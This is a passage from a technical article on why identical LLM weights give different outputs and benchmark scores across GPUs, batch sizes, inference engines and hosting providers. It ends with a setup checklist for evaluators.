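Tensor cores, the matrix units of NVIDIA chips, can also make two chips give different results, even when both run the same kernel and add in the same nominal order. NVIDIA does not document how tensor cores add numbers internally, but researchers have inferred from tests that they cut off low-order bits where the usual standard would round, and that the details vary between chip generations. Cooper and colleagues ran nine multiplications with the same kernel on all three chips. On the tensor cores, the A100 and L40S results matched every time, and the H100 results differed from both every time because its generation uses a different instruction. On the ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the standard exactly, all three chips gave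 identical results.

Large models often run on several chips at once. Each chip computes part of a sum, and the chips add their parts together, so using four chips instead of two changes how the numbers are grouped. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied between otherwise similar runs. With four chips instead of two, it usually varied more on L40S chips but often less on A100s. The number of chips clearly matters, but using more doesn't reliably increase or decrease the variation.

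Batch size can also change a request's result. A kernel that handles 32 requests has plenty of work for every processing unit, while a kernel that handles one request may have to split its sums to keep the chip busy. It may also use a different tensor-core instruction, or none. Cooper and colleagues compared a request's result in a batch with its result when processed alone. With cuBLAS, the bits differed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes they tried, for every matrix shape and on every chip.

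### How a near tie splits two texts

These differences usually leave the text unchanged, because one token is usually much more probable than any other. Cooper and colleagues recorded the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a gap of 4 makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. Switching chips in BF16 typically changed the gap by 0.063, which is enough to reverse many of these near ties.

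Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question. The texts were identical up to one point, where the model had to choose between "know" and "have":

| | Probability of "know" | Probability of "have" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 49.75% | 43.91% | know |
| Second run | 46.64% | 46.65% | have |

In the first run, the chosen token led by almost six percentage points, or only about 0.125 in logits. That is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so if the logits lay in that range, which is likely, the lead was a single rounding step. In the second run, a step in the other direction produced a virtual tie with "have" ahead, and from then on the two runs continued different sentences.

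This seems to be the usual pattern. In the BF16 runs of Cooper and colleagues, the median gap at the first differing token was also 0.125. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compares BF16 with FP16 on one chip, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100 school mathematics problems. The two formats produced different texts on 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. On the problems where the texts agreed, the median gap at comparable positions was 5.9.

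### Why long answers diverge more

Every token is another chance for a near tie to flip. If each token has the same probability $p$ of flipping, independently of the others, the probability that two runs diverge somewhere within $L$ tokens is

$$D(L) = 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in 10,000. A 200-token answer then diverges about 2% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 63% of the time. This affects reasoning models most because they write long workings before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens often have very close probabilities in these models, which would raise $p$.

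The true flip rate between chips is much higher than 1 in 10,000, at least in BF16. Cooper and colleagues found that for small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, where $\rho$ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift larger than the gap reverses the order only if it goes in the right direction, which happens half the time. With their typical shift of 0.063, this gives

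$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \rho \times 0.063 \approx 0.002 \text{ to } 0.005$$

or one flip every 200 to 500 tokens. By this estimate, between a third and two thirds of 200-token answers diverge, and practically all 10,000-token answers do.

Measurements broadly agree with this. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding and one chip at a time. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the three chips on 31% to 100% of the problems. The first difference came early, after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

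The formula is only approximate. When Cooper and colleagues applied a fuller version, the predicted share of diverging problems was typically about 1.5 times the measured share, probably because the risk of diverging varies between answers. Some answers contain many near ties and diverge early, while others contain hardly any.

The relation between $p$ and the size of the shift also explains why extra precision reduces flips but never eliminates them. The number of near ties close enough to flip falls in proportion to the shift, so a format that makes the shifts ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

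Anyone repeating such a comparison should check that the prompts are identical. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different dates start from different prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of problems appear to differ between chips, and they fixed the date in their reported runs.

### Scores from twelve configurations

Outputs with different text can still receive the same score. The most detailed evidence on scores comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two chips (L40S and A100), two chip counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used vLLM throughout and repeated every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

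The table gives the standard deviation of the twelve scores, in percentage points, for two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
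| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On three sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the standard deviations in BF16 ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points.

FP32 nearly eliminates the variation. FP16 clearly helps the chat models, but it helps the reasoning models inconsistently, and in two cases in the table FP16 scores varied more than BF16 scores. Reasoning models write such long answers that even FP16's smaller errors eventually flip a near tie between tokens. For the first model on MATH500, at least two of the twelve texts differed on 99.6% of the problems in BF16 and on 86% in FP16. The share was far lower in FP32, though the paper gives it as 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another. On average, the first difference appeared at token 65 in BF16 and at token 395 in FP16.

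The most quoted figure, 9.15 points, is a standard deviation on AIME, a test of 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a long way, and 9.15 points corresponds to about 2.7 questions. The same model's standard deviation on MATH500 is only 1.04 points, although that is about five questions.

A simple model shows how much of this comes from the number of questions. Suppose that a share $q$ of the $N$ questions changes grade between two configurations, and that each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

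$$\sqrt{q/N}$$

If 10% of the questions change grade, this is 5.8 points on AIME and 1.4 points on MATH500. The fraction that changes, $q$, varies a lot between tasks. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, a 3-billion-parameter model produced identical programs in BF16 and FP16 on only 26% of the coding problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on almost 98%. The same model's grade changed on 19% of school mathematics problems.

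The spread in Yuan and colleagues' MATH500 scores is what we would expect if about 11% of the problems changed grade between any two configurations. For AIME, the same calculation gives 50%, which would mean the model had an even chance of solving every problem. This is implausible because a model of this size should solve some of the problems almost every time and others almost never. A standard deviation calculated from twelve scores is uncertain by about a fifth, so the AIME figure of 9.15 is probably too high. The standard deviation on the A100s alone was 5.4.

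Even that smaller figure allows large differences between individual runs. On A100s in BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, depending on the batch size and the number of chips. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. On MATH500 with four A100s, it scored 85.4% at a batch size of 8 and 88.6% at a batch size of 16. A researcher could easily mistake that 3.2-point gain for the effect of a better training method.

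Over the six A100 configurations, the model's mean MATH500 score was nearly the same in BF16 (86.7%) as in FP32 (86.8%). The drift therefore looks like noise across many stacks, although it can act as a constant error on any one of them.

Answer lengths varied even more than the scores. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of answer length across the twelve configurations for each question, and averaged it over the questions. For the first reasoning model on AIME in BF16, the average was about 9,200 tokens, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was about 210 tokens. Claims that a new method shortens a model's reasoning by a few thousand tokens are therefore fragile if they depend on one greedy run over a small test.

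Averaging over many sampled answers makes scores vary much less between configurations. Yuan and colleagues also ran the first reasoning model at a temperature of 0.7, with 64 answers to each AIME problem. Across six configurations in BF16, the average score stayed between 54.2% and 55.2%, while single greedy runs on the same configurations ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. They conclude that low precision adds variance to sampled scores too, and their MATH500 results support this. Their AIME results are less clear, because with 64 answers the scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16. This part of the experiment used only A100s, so it does not test whether sampled scores agree between different chips.

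### How much of the spread comes from the chip

The twelve configurations vary three things at once, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points does not mean that L40S and A100 scores differ by nine points. Yuan and colleagues also report the spread within each chip type, which makes a rough separation possible. If $s$ is the standard deviation of all twelve scores, $s_A$ and $s_L$ are those of the six A100 and six L40S scores, and $d$ is the difference between the two chips' average scores, then

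$$11 s^2 = 5 s_A^2 + 5 s_L^2 + 3 d^2$$

For the first reasoning model on AIME, $s$ is 9.15, $s_A$ is 5.44 and $s_L$ is 11.81, which gives a $d$ of about 5 points. The standard error of $d$ is also about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On MATH500, the same calculation gives a $d$ of less than half a point.

Most of the variation was therefore between runs that used the same type of chip but different batch sizes and chip counts. An evaluator who uses only A100s but lets the batch size vary removes only a small part of it. Yuan and colleagues found no clear trend in how each factor affected the scores. Token probabilities, a more sensitive measure, varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S chips.

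Pape and colleagues compared engines on H100 chips, then repeated part of the comparison on L40s. The scores changed with the chip, but the differences between engines remained.

### A thousand identical requests

Scores can also change when the chip, the engine and all the settings stay the same. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The requests produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

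Many engineers attribute such differences to timing. A GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and if it adds each result to a total as soon as that result is ready, the order of addition depends on which calculations finish first. Yuan and colleagues likewise write that the scheduling of parallel threads determines this order.

Thinking Machines disagrees, noting that the kernels a language model normally uses to generate text do not add results in order of arrival. They either give each sum to a single processing unit or combine the subtotals in a fixed order. As a check, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

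On a server, the batch size changes with traffic. If the same requests arrived in the same groups, the server would give the same answers. A user cannot see or control the other requests, so the answers look random to that user. Because the batch causes this variation, it can also happen on TPUs and CPUs.

The strongest evidence for this explanation is that all 1,000 texts became identical after Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones. If timing had been the main cause, most of the variation should have remained.

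Timing can still affect results in a stack that uses other kernels. Cooper and colleagues tested a kernel that adds subtotals in the order they arrive, and in most cases 50 runs on one chip gave 50 different results. They also tested standard kernels, changing only the random seed, which should not affect greedy decoding. Up to 25% of the texts generated on the same chip changed, which they attribute to changes in how the engine grouped the requests.

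Thinking Machines used only one prompt and did not grade the answers, so its results cannot be used to estimate how much a benchmark score would change. But the model it tested is far larger than those in the other experiments, so near-tie flips also occur in large models.

### Token probabilities on four chips

Counting how many texts differ misses the many small shifts in token probabilities that don't change the text. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these probabilities directly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three NVIDIA chips (A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each test question 50 times alongside different, randomly chosen questions, in batches of 2 to 16. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, up to the point where the texts first differed.

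Tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 hardly varied between runs, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference must come from the softmax function. With only two possible tokens, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$p(1 - p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.063 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, and a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points.

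The size of the variation was nearly the same for all four models and all four chips, and similar for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. This suggests that models differ in their sensitivity to drift mainly because some write longer answers or more often have near-ties between their top two tokens. If so, an evaluator could estimate the risk by counting the near-ties in a single run. Fu and colleagues propose this but do not test it on benchmark scores.

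In this experiment the variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches. The results are compatible because Fu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the other questions in the batch on the same chip, and a larger batch has more of those questions. Yuan and colleagues instead changed the type and number of chips while keeping the batch size fixed.

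Fu and colleagues compared each chip only with itself, so the similar variation on the Huawei and NVIDIA chips does not show that a model gives the same answers on an Ascend 910 as on an A100. Two chips can each vary by one percentage point around quite different averages.

### Comparisons across vendors

One of the few controlled comparisons of TPUs, GPUs and CPUs concerns AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them. It generates several candidate structures and returns the one with the highest score, so here, also, a different chip can change which of two nearly tied candidates is returned. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) found that the returned structure changed in 18.0% of 300 predictions between two generations of TPU and in 20.7% between a TPU and an NVIDIA L4. Its correctness changed in fewer than 4% of predictions,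 compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the random seed.

The equivalent experiment is missing for language models. It would run the same weights, prompts and settings on NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, and compare the graded answers question by question. Yuan and colleagues used only NVIDIA chips, as did Cooper and colleagues, who describe exact agreement between vendors as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that switching vendors also changes the compiler and kernels, so researchers can rarely change the chip alone.

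BF16 rounds equally coarsely on every make of chip, so drift between vendors may well be similar in size to drift between NVIDIA chips. But when Wen and colleagues ran random models on five makes of chip, the models disagreed far more often on some makes than on others, and some of those disagreements were outright faults. The NVIDIA experiments show that drift can produce a two-point gap in scores, but they cannot establish that drift is the cause when a model scores two points lower on another vendor's chip.

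## Setting up the inference software so that it does not change the score

Evaluators have little control over how a chip rounds, but they choose the inference engine and its settings. In one comparison, changing only the engine moved a model's score by more than 16 points on the same chip. Most of that gap came from two default settings that evaluators can switch off. Speed optimisations, which alter the rounding, caused smaller differences that are harder to remove.

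### Five engines on one chip

Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face transformers as the reference. To isolate the engine's effect, they used a single H100, FP16 weights and greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves, so every engine should have received the same prompt. They repeated each combination with twelve random seeds.

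The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
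| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

The 16.60-point gap is much larger than most. Half of the gaps are below 3.5 points, and only two exceed 10, both because Ollama scored much lower than the other engines. On GPQA, each question is worth half a point, so a 4-point gap is eight questions.

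Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem, because most scores were identical across all twelve seeds. The distilled model scored 61.87% on GSM8K every time with Ollama and 78.47% every time with transformers. Its final answers differed between the two engines on 27% of the questions.

The ranking of the models was more stable than their scores. Running the models on five engines and four benchmarks produced 20 rankings, 19 of which matched the reference. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA. In the reference, Qwen3 4B led the distilled model by five questions (35.86% to 33.33%), but with LMDeploy it trailed by one (35.35% to 35.86%). Most of the models had scores that were far apart, so the result is weak evidence that the ranking of two close competitors would be stable.

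Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test for two of the models on L40 chips. The largest gap between engines was 17.21 points, compared with 16.60 on the H100. No engine's score moved by more than one point when the chip changed, so on this benchmark the choice of engine affected scores far more than the choice between these two NVIDIA chips.

The engine also affected results on JailbreakBench, a safety test that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The distilled model's compliance rate varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust. Pape and colleagues investigated causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so it is unclear whether a hidden default or rounding produced this difference. Until the cause is known, a developer who tests a model's safety on one engine and deploys it on another should repeat the test there.

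### An extra token and a hidden penalty

To find the causes, the researchers changed one feature at a time on three of the models: the distilled model, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The table shows the range of score changes, in points, across the models and engines each change applied to.

| Change | Engines | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | Ollama, LMDeploy | +4.7 to +8.3 | 0 to +4.6 |
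| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | 0 to +11.7 | 0 to +2.0 |
| Turn off prefix caching | Ollama, llama.cpp, SGLang, vLLM | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

The first cause is an extra beginning-of-sequence token. Many models are designed for prompts that start with this special token, and their chat templates usually insert it. Ollama also added one, even in the "raw" mode that should leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy did the same for the distilled model. The prompt then probably started with two, which would have been rare in training. Removing Ollama's extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score by 8.34 points and the distilled model's by 7.35. Removing LMDeploy's raised the distilled model's score by 4.70 points.

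The repetition penalty had the largest single effect, 11.67 points for the distilled model on GSM8K, although it gave Llama only 1.67. In the usual form, a penalty $\theta$ changes the logit $z$ of every recently used token to

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Ollama's default repetition penalty was 1.1, and its parameter list gives a default window of 64 tokens. For example, a model working through a sum might need to write the digit 7 again. If the 7 has a logit of 20 and the next candidate, an 8 that has not appeared recently, has 18.5, the 7 is about 4.5 times as probable before the penalty is applied. The penalty divides the 7's logit by 1.1, lowering it to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks the 8. Mathematical working constantly repeats numbers and symbols, which is probably why the penalty harms it so much.

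Neither default changed Qwen3 4B's score on either benchmark. Its template uses no beginning-of-sequence token, and turning off the penalty changed only some of its individual answers. Evaluators have to check an installation with the model they are testing, because someone who checked an Ollama installation with Qwen3 4B would have found nothing wrong and could then have lost ten points running Llama on it.

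Random sampling does not help either. At a temperature of 0.7, Ollama's GSM8K scores were about 73% for Llama and 62% for the distilled model, close to the greedy results.

### Optimisations that change the rounding

The other three rows of the table cover features that mathematically should not change the result. But they change the order of the arithmetic or how the engine breaks ties, which can lead it to choose a different token when two are nearly tied.

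Prefix caching saves the attention results for the beginning of a prompt so the engine can reuse them for other prompts that begin the same way. This helps on benchmarks that put the same instructions or worked examples before each question. But the engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes how it groups the sums. The largest effect was on Ollama, where turning the cache off raised the distilled model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. On llama.cpp, turning it off lowered the score by one question.

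A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernel launches that an NVIDIA chip can replay without waiting for instructions from the main processor. Turning graphs off never changed a GPQA score by more than three questions. Replaying a graph should do the same arithmetic as launching the kernels individually, so these small differences probably arise because the engine uses other kernels or pads its inputs differently when it records a graph.

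Making LMDeploy break exact ties as PyTorch does lowered the distilled model's GPQA score by 3.54 points and Qwen3 4B's by half a point. With those corrections, LMDeploy ranks the two models in the same order as the reference, so the only ranking reversal in the experiment depended on how one engine breaks ties. The distilled model got the same GPQA score with all twelve seeds. The score should have varied between runs if hardware timing had decided the ties, so in this case the engine may have been using its own consistent rule.

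They also found that llama.cpp and Ollama add up some intermediate results in FP32 where other engines use FP16, but did not measure how many points this changes the score by. When they compared the engines layer by layer, they found that small differences built up gradually through the model rather than coming from any single layer.

Verma measured the effect of changing the attention kernels within one engine, vLLM, which can use either the FlashAttention or the FlashInfer library. Both libraries implement the same attention formula. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding. Switching libraries changed the text of 52% of the answers with a limit of 256 tokens per answer and 55% with a limit of 512. The figures were 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Mistral-7B. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same library differed on only 0.86% of the answers, so run-to-run variation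 explains almost none of the change.

A similar test of prefix caching used 200 prompts with a shared beginning and answers of at most 128 tokens. Turning the cache on changed 51.5% of the outputs from Qwen3-8B, 41.5% from Llama-3.1-8B and 30% from Mistral-7B. Most of these changes do not affect the grade, and Verma found almost no net effect on GSM8K scores in a separate paired test.

The cache also makes a result depend on what the engine processed earlier. It is empty for the first question in a run, but may already hold part of the prompt for later ones. Two runs with the same settings can therefore perform different arithmetic if the questions arrive in a different order or if someone restarts the server halfway through.

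### What remains after aligning the settings

Evaluators can roughly estimate from the published scores how much of the engine effect they can remove. On GSM8K, the distilled model scores 78.24% with LMDeploy without its extra token, and between 78.24% and 78.47% with llama.cpp, SGLang, vLLM and the reference. These five scores differ by at most 0.23 points, or three questions out of 1,319.

Ollama is harder to judge, because Pape and colleagues corrected one default at a time. For Llama on GSM8K, the gains from the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly Ollama's 9.9-point shortfall against the reference. For the distilled model they add up to 19.0 points, more than the whole shortfall of 16.6, so the two effects must overlap. Correcting both would probably bring Ollama close to the other engines on this benchmark, but confirming that would take another run.

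On GPQA, the distilled model's scores still range from 31.31% to 35.86% with Ollama excluded, a gap of nine questions, and removing LMDeploy's extra token does not narrow it. Rounding alone would produce differences of this size on a small test. If a fifth of the 198 questions changed grade between two engines, with gains and losses equally likely, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. None of the optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores, which also fits with noise.

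The LiveCodeBench gaps of up to 5.7 points remain unexplained because the researchers did not test for causes on that benchmark or on the 30-billion-parameter models. Some of those gaps may come from an unidentified default setting.

No engine scored highest on all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Transformers had the best average rank, but it was the sole leader in only 7 combinations, and vLLM would have ranked first without GSM8K. An evaluator who tries several engines and reports the highest score is therefore mostly picking the one whose rounding errors happened to raise the score. For the distilled model on LiveCodeBench, this would have added 4.6 points to the reference score. Choosing the engine before seeing any results avoids this problem.

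### Defaults that change with the machine

Pape and colleagues kept the hardware fixed within each comparison. Some engines choose their defaults based on the chip, so the same command can run a different computation on another machine.

According to vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support*, vLLM tries FlashAttention first on NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper chips, such as the A100 and H100, and FlashInfer first on the newer data-centre Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Moving a benchmark from an H100 to a B200 may therefore switch vLLM from FlashAttention to FlashInfer even if no setting changes, and that same switch changed about half of the Qwen3-8B texts. The option `--attention-backend` fixes the choice, and vLLM stops with an error if the chip cannot run the chosen backend.

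An evaluator who specifies the same attention library on every chip may still get different versions of it. By default, vLLM uses FlashAttention 4 on Blackwell, 3 on Hopper and 2 on older chips. Its documentation lists only version 2 as available on all three generations, so an evaluator who wants the closest match can request that version throughout. SGLang's defaults also depend on the chip. According to its *attention backend* documentation, standard models use FlashAttention 3 on Hopper, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM kernels on Blackwell and usually FlashInfer on older chips.

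A setting that is harmless on one machine can also cause errors on another. According to SGLang's documentation, Gemma 4 returns incorrect output when it runs on AMD's aiter kernels with batched requests and an attention cache stored in FP8, an 8-bit format that saves memory. With the cache in BF16, the output is correct at every batch size. An evaluator would have to read the documentation to learn that this is an infrastructure fault with a known remedy.

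Ollama sets the default context length, the number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, according to the chip's memory. Ollama's *context length* gives the defaults as about 4,000 tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens, the question could drop out of its context on a graphics card with little memory, while the same model could answer properly on a card with more. The resulting gap in scores would look like a hardware fault.

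By default, a vLLM server takes sampling settings from the file `generation_config.json` in the model's repository, if there is one. A request that leaves out the temperature may then use the value that the model's creators recommend, while another engine uses its own default. Starting the server with `--generation-config vllm` makes it ignore the file.

The limit on answer length usually comes from the test program. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

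| Limit (tokens) | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, the score of 51.55% looks plausible for a mediocre model, and only the share of unfinished answers shows that the limit lowered it. The right limit depends on the model and its mode. With reasoning mode on, the same model used all 256 tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

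### Tool requests that never reach the model

In benchmarks of coding agents, the model has to call tools, such as a program that reads a file. The test program normally sends the tool descriptions in a separate field of the request. The engine must insert them into the prompt and recognise tool calls in the model's reply, and engines differ in how they do this.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool-calling request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 because a flag in those models' templates marked them as unable to use tools, while llama.cpp ran the same weights without an error. vLLM rejected the request for both models tested until Tang and Zheng added two launch options. SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

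The test program recorded each refusal as if the model had replied without calling a tool. A simple analysis would score Gemma-3-4B at 0%, although the model had never run. When Tang and Zheng put the tool descriptions in the prompt text instead, every reply the model gave contained a valid call.

Sending everything as text does not help every model. Llama-3.2-3B produced valid calls 60% of the time with the standard request, 82% when the prompt also described the tools, and 44% when only the prompt described them. These percentages come from eight runs per model and are too uncertain to support any ranking. The refusals happened on every run, so they are not in doubt. However, Tang and Zheng used only one version of Ollama (0.30.8), and later versions may accept other models.

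Forcing the engine to produce only valid tool calls can create another problem. With this constraint, all nine local models passed a one-step test, but the weaker ones could not stop calling tools in longer tasks. One ran for 869 turns before the researchers cut it off.

### A setup checklist

The steps below first address mistakes that change the task and end with those that affect only rounding. Before starting the full benchmark, an evaluator should run the checks on a few dozen questions with the model under test.

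1. Fix the exact model files and engine version, ideally in a container that every machine uses. To confirm this, compare checksums of the weight, tokenizer and template files, and read the version number that the running engine reports.

2. Apply the chat template once, outside the engine, and convert the result to token IDs. Send the IDs themselves if the engine accepts them. Then compare the exact IDs that reach the model with those from the reference tokenizer. If the engine reports only the number of prompt tokens, a count that is one too high still suggests an extra beginning-of-sequence token.

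3. State every decoding setting in the request, including those that should do nothing: temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0 and no other penalties. Then run the same questions with the penalty left out. If the texts change by more than they do between two identical runs, the engine's default is not neutral.

4. Set the context length and the answer limit explicitly. Look at the reason that the engine gives for ending each answer, and raise the limit until almost none end by reaching it. The context must be long enough for the prompt and the longest permitted answer together.

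5. For tool benchmarks, send one simple request per model and read the server's raw reply. Count refused requests and timeouts separately from the model's own failures.

6. Choose the number format for the weights and the attention cache, and name the attention kernel and its version. The engine's startup log should show the same choices on every machine. An error at this point is useful, because the alternative may be a silent substitute.

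7. Turn off prefix caching, or at least use the same setting everywhere, and treat CUDA graphs in the same way. Run the questions twice, one at a time and in a different order. On one machine the texts should nearly all match, as they did in Verma's repeated runs. Exact repetition may need further settings, and according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, vLLM offers it only on the same hardware and with the same version.

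8. Compare the result with a reference run in transformers. Up to the point where two texts first differ, the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities should be very close. For most engines, Pape and colleagues found a typical difference below 0.01, which is about 1% of the probability. A difference of 0.1 or more, or texts that nearly all diverge within the first dozen tokens, suggests that one of the earlier steps went wrong.

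## Testing a hosted model whose hardware is hidden

Most of the checks in the setup list need access to the machine. An evaluator who calls a model over the internet gets back only text, a token count and perhaps a few probabilities. The provider chooses the chip, the engine and many of the settings, and can change any of them between requests. The evaluator can still compare outputs between providers, between days, or between a provider and a copy of the same weights on a known machine.

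### What can change between two requests

Some services are routers, which pass each request to one of several hosting companies instead of running the model themselves. Of the 200 inference systems that Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 51 were platforms that run models for their customers and 28 were routers. OpenRouter, a popular router, spreads requests for a model across providers by default and favours the cheaper ones. A benchmark run with that default can mix answers from several companies, each with its own chips and engine. The caller can avoid this by naming a single permitted provider in every request.

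Naming the provider of a hosted model does not identify the system that runs it. A large provider may run one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Claude. It may also quantise the weights to save money without mentioning it in its catalogue, or install a new engine under the same model name. Pape and colleagues want providers to return a system fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the system behind the interface changes. If the code changed in the middle of a run, the evaluator would know that the two halves may not be comparable. The evaluator would still not know what had changed, and the method works only if the provider updates the code every time.

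*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) examined services that host open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. The researchers found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices mostly stayed near the official price, while speed, context length, supported request formats and error messages varied much more. Some interfaces returned an incorrect status code or an empty error message when a request failed, which makes failed requests hard to distinguish from bad answers. The researchers work for a company that operates a routing service, and they report that routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. They did not test whether the cheaper answers were equally good, and they warn readers not to assume so.

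### A hundred labels for one sentence

Social scientists often use language models to classify text, and a common recommendation is to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero so that others can reproduce the labels. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this advice on OpenRouter. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through 33 hosting providers. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. In total, they collected about a million labels.

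Through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, every sentence did.

Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict test. If every request had the same probability $e$ of departing from a sentence's usual label, the share of unanimous sentences would be

$$(1 - e)^{100}$$

An $e$ of about 1.3% makes 26% of sentences unanimous, and an $e$ of about 0.08% makes 92% unanimous. In practice, odd labels probably cluster on borderline sentences, so these are only rough equivalents, but they show that even a low rate of odd labels can leave few sentences unanimous.

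For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, so choosing one provider would have removed less than half of it. Changing batches are a likely cause, as in the experiment by Thinking Machines. Mixed chips within one provider could have the same effect, and the two causes cannot be told apart from the labels alone.

### Fifteen providers of one model

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and many companies began to sell access to it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and their providers, soon ran AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems, 32 times at each provider. Willison (2025) reports the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six providers each had a median score of 93.3% (28 of 30 problems), and the lowest-scoring provider had 36.7%.

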